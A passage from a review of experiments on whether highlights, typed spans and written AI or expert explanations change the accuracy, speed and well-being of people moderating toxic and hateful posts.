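Besides the gain on subtly toxic posts described earlier, expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. People caught more abuse and also let more harmless posts through, which is better than becoming more lenient or more strict. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy less on subtly toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 points on the misleading harmless ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Both kinds of explanation increased the time per post by more than four seconds, or about 40%.

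Showing participants only the name of the targeted group added almost as much time, though they had just a word or two to read, and it didn't improve overall accuracy. More participants called this version mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% for each of the full explanations). An unlabeled highlight on "women" or "Catholics" gives a moderator much the same information. It shows whom the post is about, but she has to work out the accusation herself.

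Expert explanations may have helped partly because they revealed the right answer. The experts were two of the researchers, who had picked hard posts whose labels they agreed on. A note that a post contains only harmless swearing more or less states the verdict. Showing another group the correct verdicts without reasons would have made it possible to measure how much the reasons themselves contributed. There were also only ten posts of each kind, so one unusually good or bad explanation noticeably affects the averages.

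One of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations, described earlier, made people much less accurate. But on a post denying that a transgender woman is a woman, its explanation raised accuracy from 39.7% to 60.2%, slightly more than the experts' explanation, which raised it to 58.1%. Explanations in this format can therefore help when they are correct. The researchers report that GPT-4 was correct on eight of the ten subtly toxic posts, but they didn't test whether its explanations helped people.

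### When a reason argues for the wrong answer

A fluent explanation can lead people to the wrong answer because it sounds reasonable. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, using 2,400 respondents and 100 tweets from HateXplain. They told GPT-3 which label to argue for, whether or not it was correct. Separate groups then rated how hateful each tweet was, from 1 to 5.

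| | No explanation | Argues "hateful" | Argues "not hateful" | Both, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful tweets | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful tweets | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

People's ratings moved towards whichever label GPT-3's explanation supported, except that explanations for the hateful label didn't raise the already high ratings of hateful tweets. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step, explanations for the hateful label no longer had much effect on harmless tweets (3.25), but they raised the rating of hateful tweets to 4.39. The long explanations for the wrong label may have been too convoluted to convince people.

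The researchers' estimate that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets is probably too high. For each tweet, they compared the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation with that of three who didn't, and counted any difference as a misclassification. But panels of three often disagree by chance. If 60% of readers would call a tweet hateful, two independent panels reach different verdicts 46% of the time. HateXplain's annotators had split on half of these tweets, so readers were probably about that divided on many of them. *Explainability and Hate Speech* makes a related objection, citing evidence that non-professionals often change their minds about a post's toxicity even when they learn nothing new. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that explanations persuaded people.

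Wang and colleagues recommend showing the arguments for both labels. This removed the pull toward either label, but average ratings returned to where they were without any explanation, so showing both seems to protect people from a bad argument more than it helps them decide. The paired step-by-step arguments were also long, averaging 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who saw them didn't scroll to the end. Some may have read only the argument for "hateful", which came first. Excluding these 69 ratings further reduced the number of misclassified tweets.

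A highlight can also make a wrong flag look justified, as with "stupid" in the comment about the burnt lasagne. But unlike a written argument, it contains no interpretation of the word, so the moderator can easily reread the sentence and disagree.

### Hints about what the first verdict missed

An explanation normally repeats the grounds for a verdict. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to name cues that a first verdict had not taken into account. During training, they rewarded the model only if the cues occurred in the text and allowed a better decision than the first verdict alone.

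In a test of the cues, 232 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a verdict from one group of annotators, college-educated millennial Asian women. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of all the annotators. Each participant judged seven conversations under each of four conditions.

| Help besides the first verdict | Accuracy | 95% interval |
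|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Cues chosen without regard to the first verdict | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| A second verdict, from a trained model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Cues that the first verdict missed | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The relevant reason produced an improvement of 11 points, the largest in any of these experiments. The second verdict didn't help people in this trial, although the researchers calculated that it contained at least as much useful information. This weakens the suspicion that Zhang's expert explanations worked only by giving away the answer.

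However, the trial provides little evidence about ordinary moderation. Participants who received no cues performed at about chance, and the "error" they had to catch was one group's disagreement with a larger group. Guo's model had learned from other conversations what the majority tends to think, so its cues may have improved people's guesses about the majority more than their judgement of toxicity. The model, Qwen3-8B, was also small.

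Attributions seem flawed as a tool for checking because they can omit the words a moderator needs. To reject a flag on "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting", a moderator needs to see "stop calling", but a highlight that faithfully shows what the classifier used will leave those words out if the classifier overlooked them.

### Moderators' preferences and well-being

In the Snapchat experiment, 84% of the professional moderators preferred typed spans to the alternatives, and 60% said they used them consistently. Only 8% said they used the policy text consistently; most moderators consulted it when in doubt. The moderators were also faster with typed spans, but people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Among Zhang's participants, 77.1% of those given GPT-3.5's explanations said these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78.1% of those given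 expert ones, but only the expert explanations improved overall accuracy.

Asking people to rate explanations can't replace testing their decisions. Liartis and colleagues had 18 people from organisations concerned with online safety rate their system's explanations. In English, the version built on Claude scored 4.24 out of 5 for content and 4.66 for fluency. Explanations of mistaken flags scored lower for content but were still fluent. The raters had also labelled the texts, so they may have been more likely to notice a bad reason than a moderator who reads the post and the explanation together.

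For people who read abuse all day, emotional strain matters as well as speed and accuracy. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 crowd workers to check 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hatred of Asian people, half of them wrongly. One group saw no explanations, another saw LIME highlights, and a third group saw a slightly altered version of each tweet that the classifier would have accepted. The workers rated six negative feelings before and after the task, and the total rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlights.

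Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people glance at the worst words without taking in the whole sentence. Carton and colleagues blame the same habit for missed toxicity, so part of the comfort may come from reading less carefully. Nguyen's participants were more accurate with highlights than with altered tweets, but the researchers report no significant gain over no explanation. Even the advantage over altered tweets is uncertain, since the effect calculated from the paper's printed averages is about a third as large as the one it reports.

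With altered tweets, negative feelings rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 points among the others. Asian participants also finished faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349. A platform that cared only about speed would therefore have a reason to assign such posts to the people they hurt most. The researchers made many comparisons, and several of these results only just reached statistical significance, so they need to be replicated before anyone organizes work around them.

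Another way to protect moderators is to hide the worst words rather than colour them. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people judge 100 Korean news comments. The comparison group saw targets highlighted and offensive words underlined. Other groups saw a grey box over the target, a milder paraphrase of the offensive words, or both with an option to reveal the originals. The researchers also marked words in harmless comments so that participants couldn't tell from the marks which comments were harmful.

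| | Accuracy | Hateful comments caught | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked | 0.79 | 0.62 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 0.75 | 0.54 | 18.1 |
| Offensive words paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 0.79 | 0.71 | 25.2 |

Everyone felt worse and more tired afterwards, and no version changed this significantly. People who saw comments with hidden or softened words rated them as less severe, though, and 75% of the paraphrasing group believed the feature had protected their well-being. The versions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in hateful comments caught, but they did in time taken, with softer wording adding nearly five seconds per comment.

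In interviews, some participants described how the visible words guided them. One who saw underlined insults said they "focused on the underlined words" to decide whether a comment was hateful. Some who saw paraphrases said they judged the content as a whole. These accounts fit Carton's explanation, but Park and colleagues had no group without marks, so their experiment can't show whether marking words made people miss more abuse.

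### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that measured decisions with and without an explanation. Each row shows the effect of adding the explanation to whatever else people saw.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | How often the advice was right | Accuracy | Time per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | Crowd workers | Highlights beside a prediction | 38% of predictions | No change | 1.9 seconds faster |
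| *Explainability and Hate Speech* | Professionals | Typed spans | 90% of flags, 80% of explanations | No change | 1.3 seconds faster |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Crowd workers | LIME highlights | 50% of flags | No significant gain reported | No significant gain reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Text by experts | 100% of explanations | Up 4.7 points | 4.3 seconds slower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Text by GPT-3.5 | 83% of explanations | No change | 4.4 seconds slower |
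| Guo and colleagues | Crowd workers | Cues missed by the first verdict | Not reported | Up 11.1 points | Not reported |

None of these results supports using ordinary highlights to catch a classifier's errors. Carton's experiment came closest, since highlights alone reduced participants' false alarms, but participants also missed more toxic comments. Two experiments suggest that highlights save time, though in Carton's they only saved time that showing the prediction had added. The Snapchat result is stronger because its participants were professionals doing something close to their real work, but it depends on good typed spans, which software couldn't yet produce.

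The contrast between speed and accuracy is probably due in large part to the format of the explanation. A highlight is quick to take in, but it points to words that most readers would have noticed anyway. For a moderator who knows the policy, a role such as "dehumanising comparison" saves a step by linking the words to a rule, while the policy paragraph by itself adds nothing new. A written explanation can add what the post leaves unsaid, but it takes time to read and think about.

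Expertise also affects how people respond to explanations. Zhang's crowd workers chose the right action for fewer than half of the subtly toxic posts, so they had more to learn from an expert than moderators who have applied the same policy for years. Written explanations may not raise those moderators' accuracy by seven points, and the moderators may not be as easy to persuade as Wang's respondents. None of these experiments exposed professionals to persuasive written arguments for the wrong decision.

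The classifier's error rate affects what an experiment can detect and how useful highlights are. If 90% of flags are right and highlights make a moderator wrongly reject five more of every 100 right flags, they must also help her reject 45 more of every 100 wrong flags to keep her overall accuracy the same. If half the flags are wrong, five more are enough. Highlights therefore have the best chance of improving accuracy in a queue with many false alarms, such as a set of appeals or borderline scores. They have the least chance where the classifier is nearly always right, which is also where a moderator is most likely to stop checking.

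Highlights should still help with false alarms caused by group names, because an attribution that marks "gay" reveals the mistake. The experiments mixed such cases with sarcasm, quotations and borderline insults, so averaging the results could have hidden a benefit limited to group names. A better test would give professional moderators real flags, including many false alarms caused by group names. Some moderators would see no highlights, some would see faithful attributions, and others would see highlights from a tagger trained to imitate annotators. If faithful attributions help by showing which words the classifier relied on, moderators should reject more of these false alarms with them than with the tagger, which would mark whatever looks most like an insult. The test should also include abusive posts whose worst part lies outside the highlight, to measure how many more of those posts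 moderators miss when they see highlights.

Carton and colleagues suggest asking moderators for a decision before showing them any advice, which could reduce the influence of a wrong prediction. But moderators would then have already read the whole comment carefully, so most of the time saved by highlights would be lost.

Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving written explanations for hard posts. In a queue of 1,000 posts with 100 hard ones, the explanations would add about seven minutes at the rate measured in their study, while typed spans on the other 900 would save 20 minutes at the Snapchat rate. A platform could therefore save time overall while slowing moderators down on the posts where care is most useful. But it would first have to identify the hard posts. Zhang and colleagues did so by checking a classifier's answers against known labels, which a live site doesn't have.
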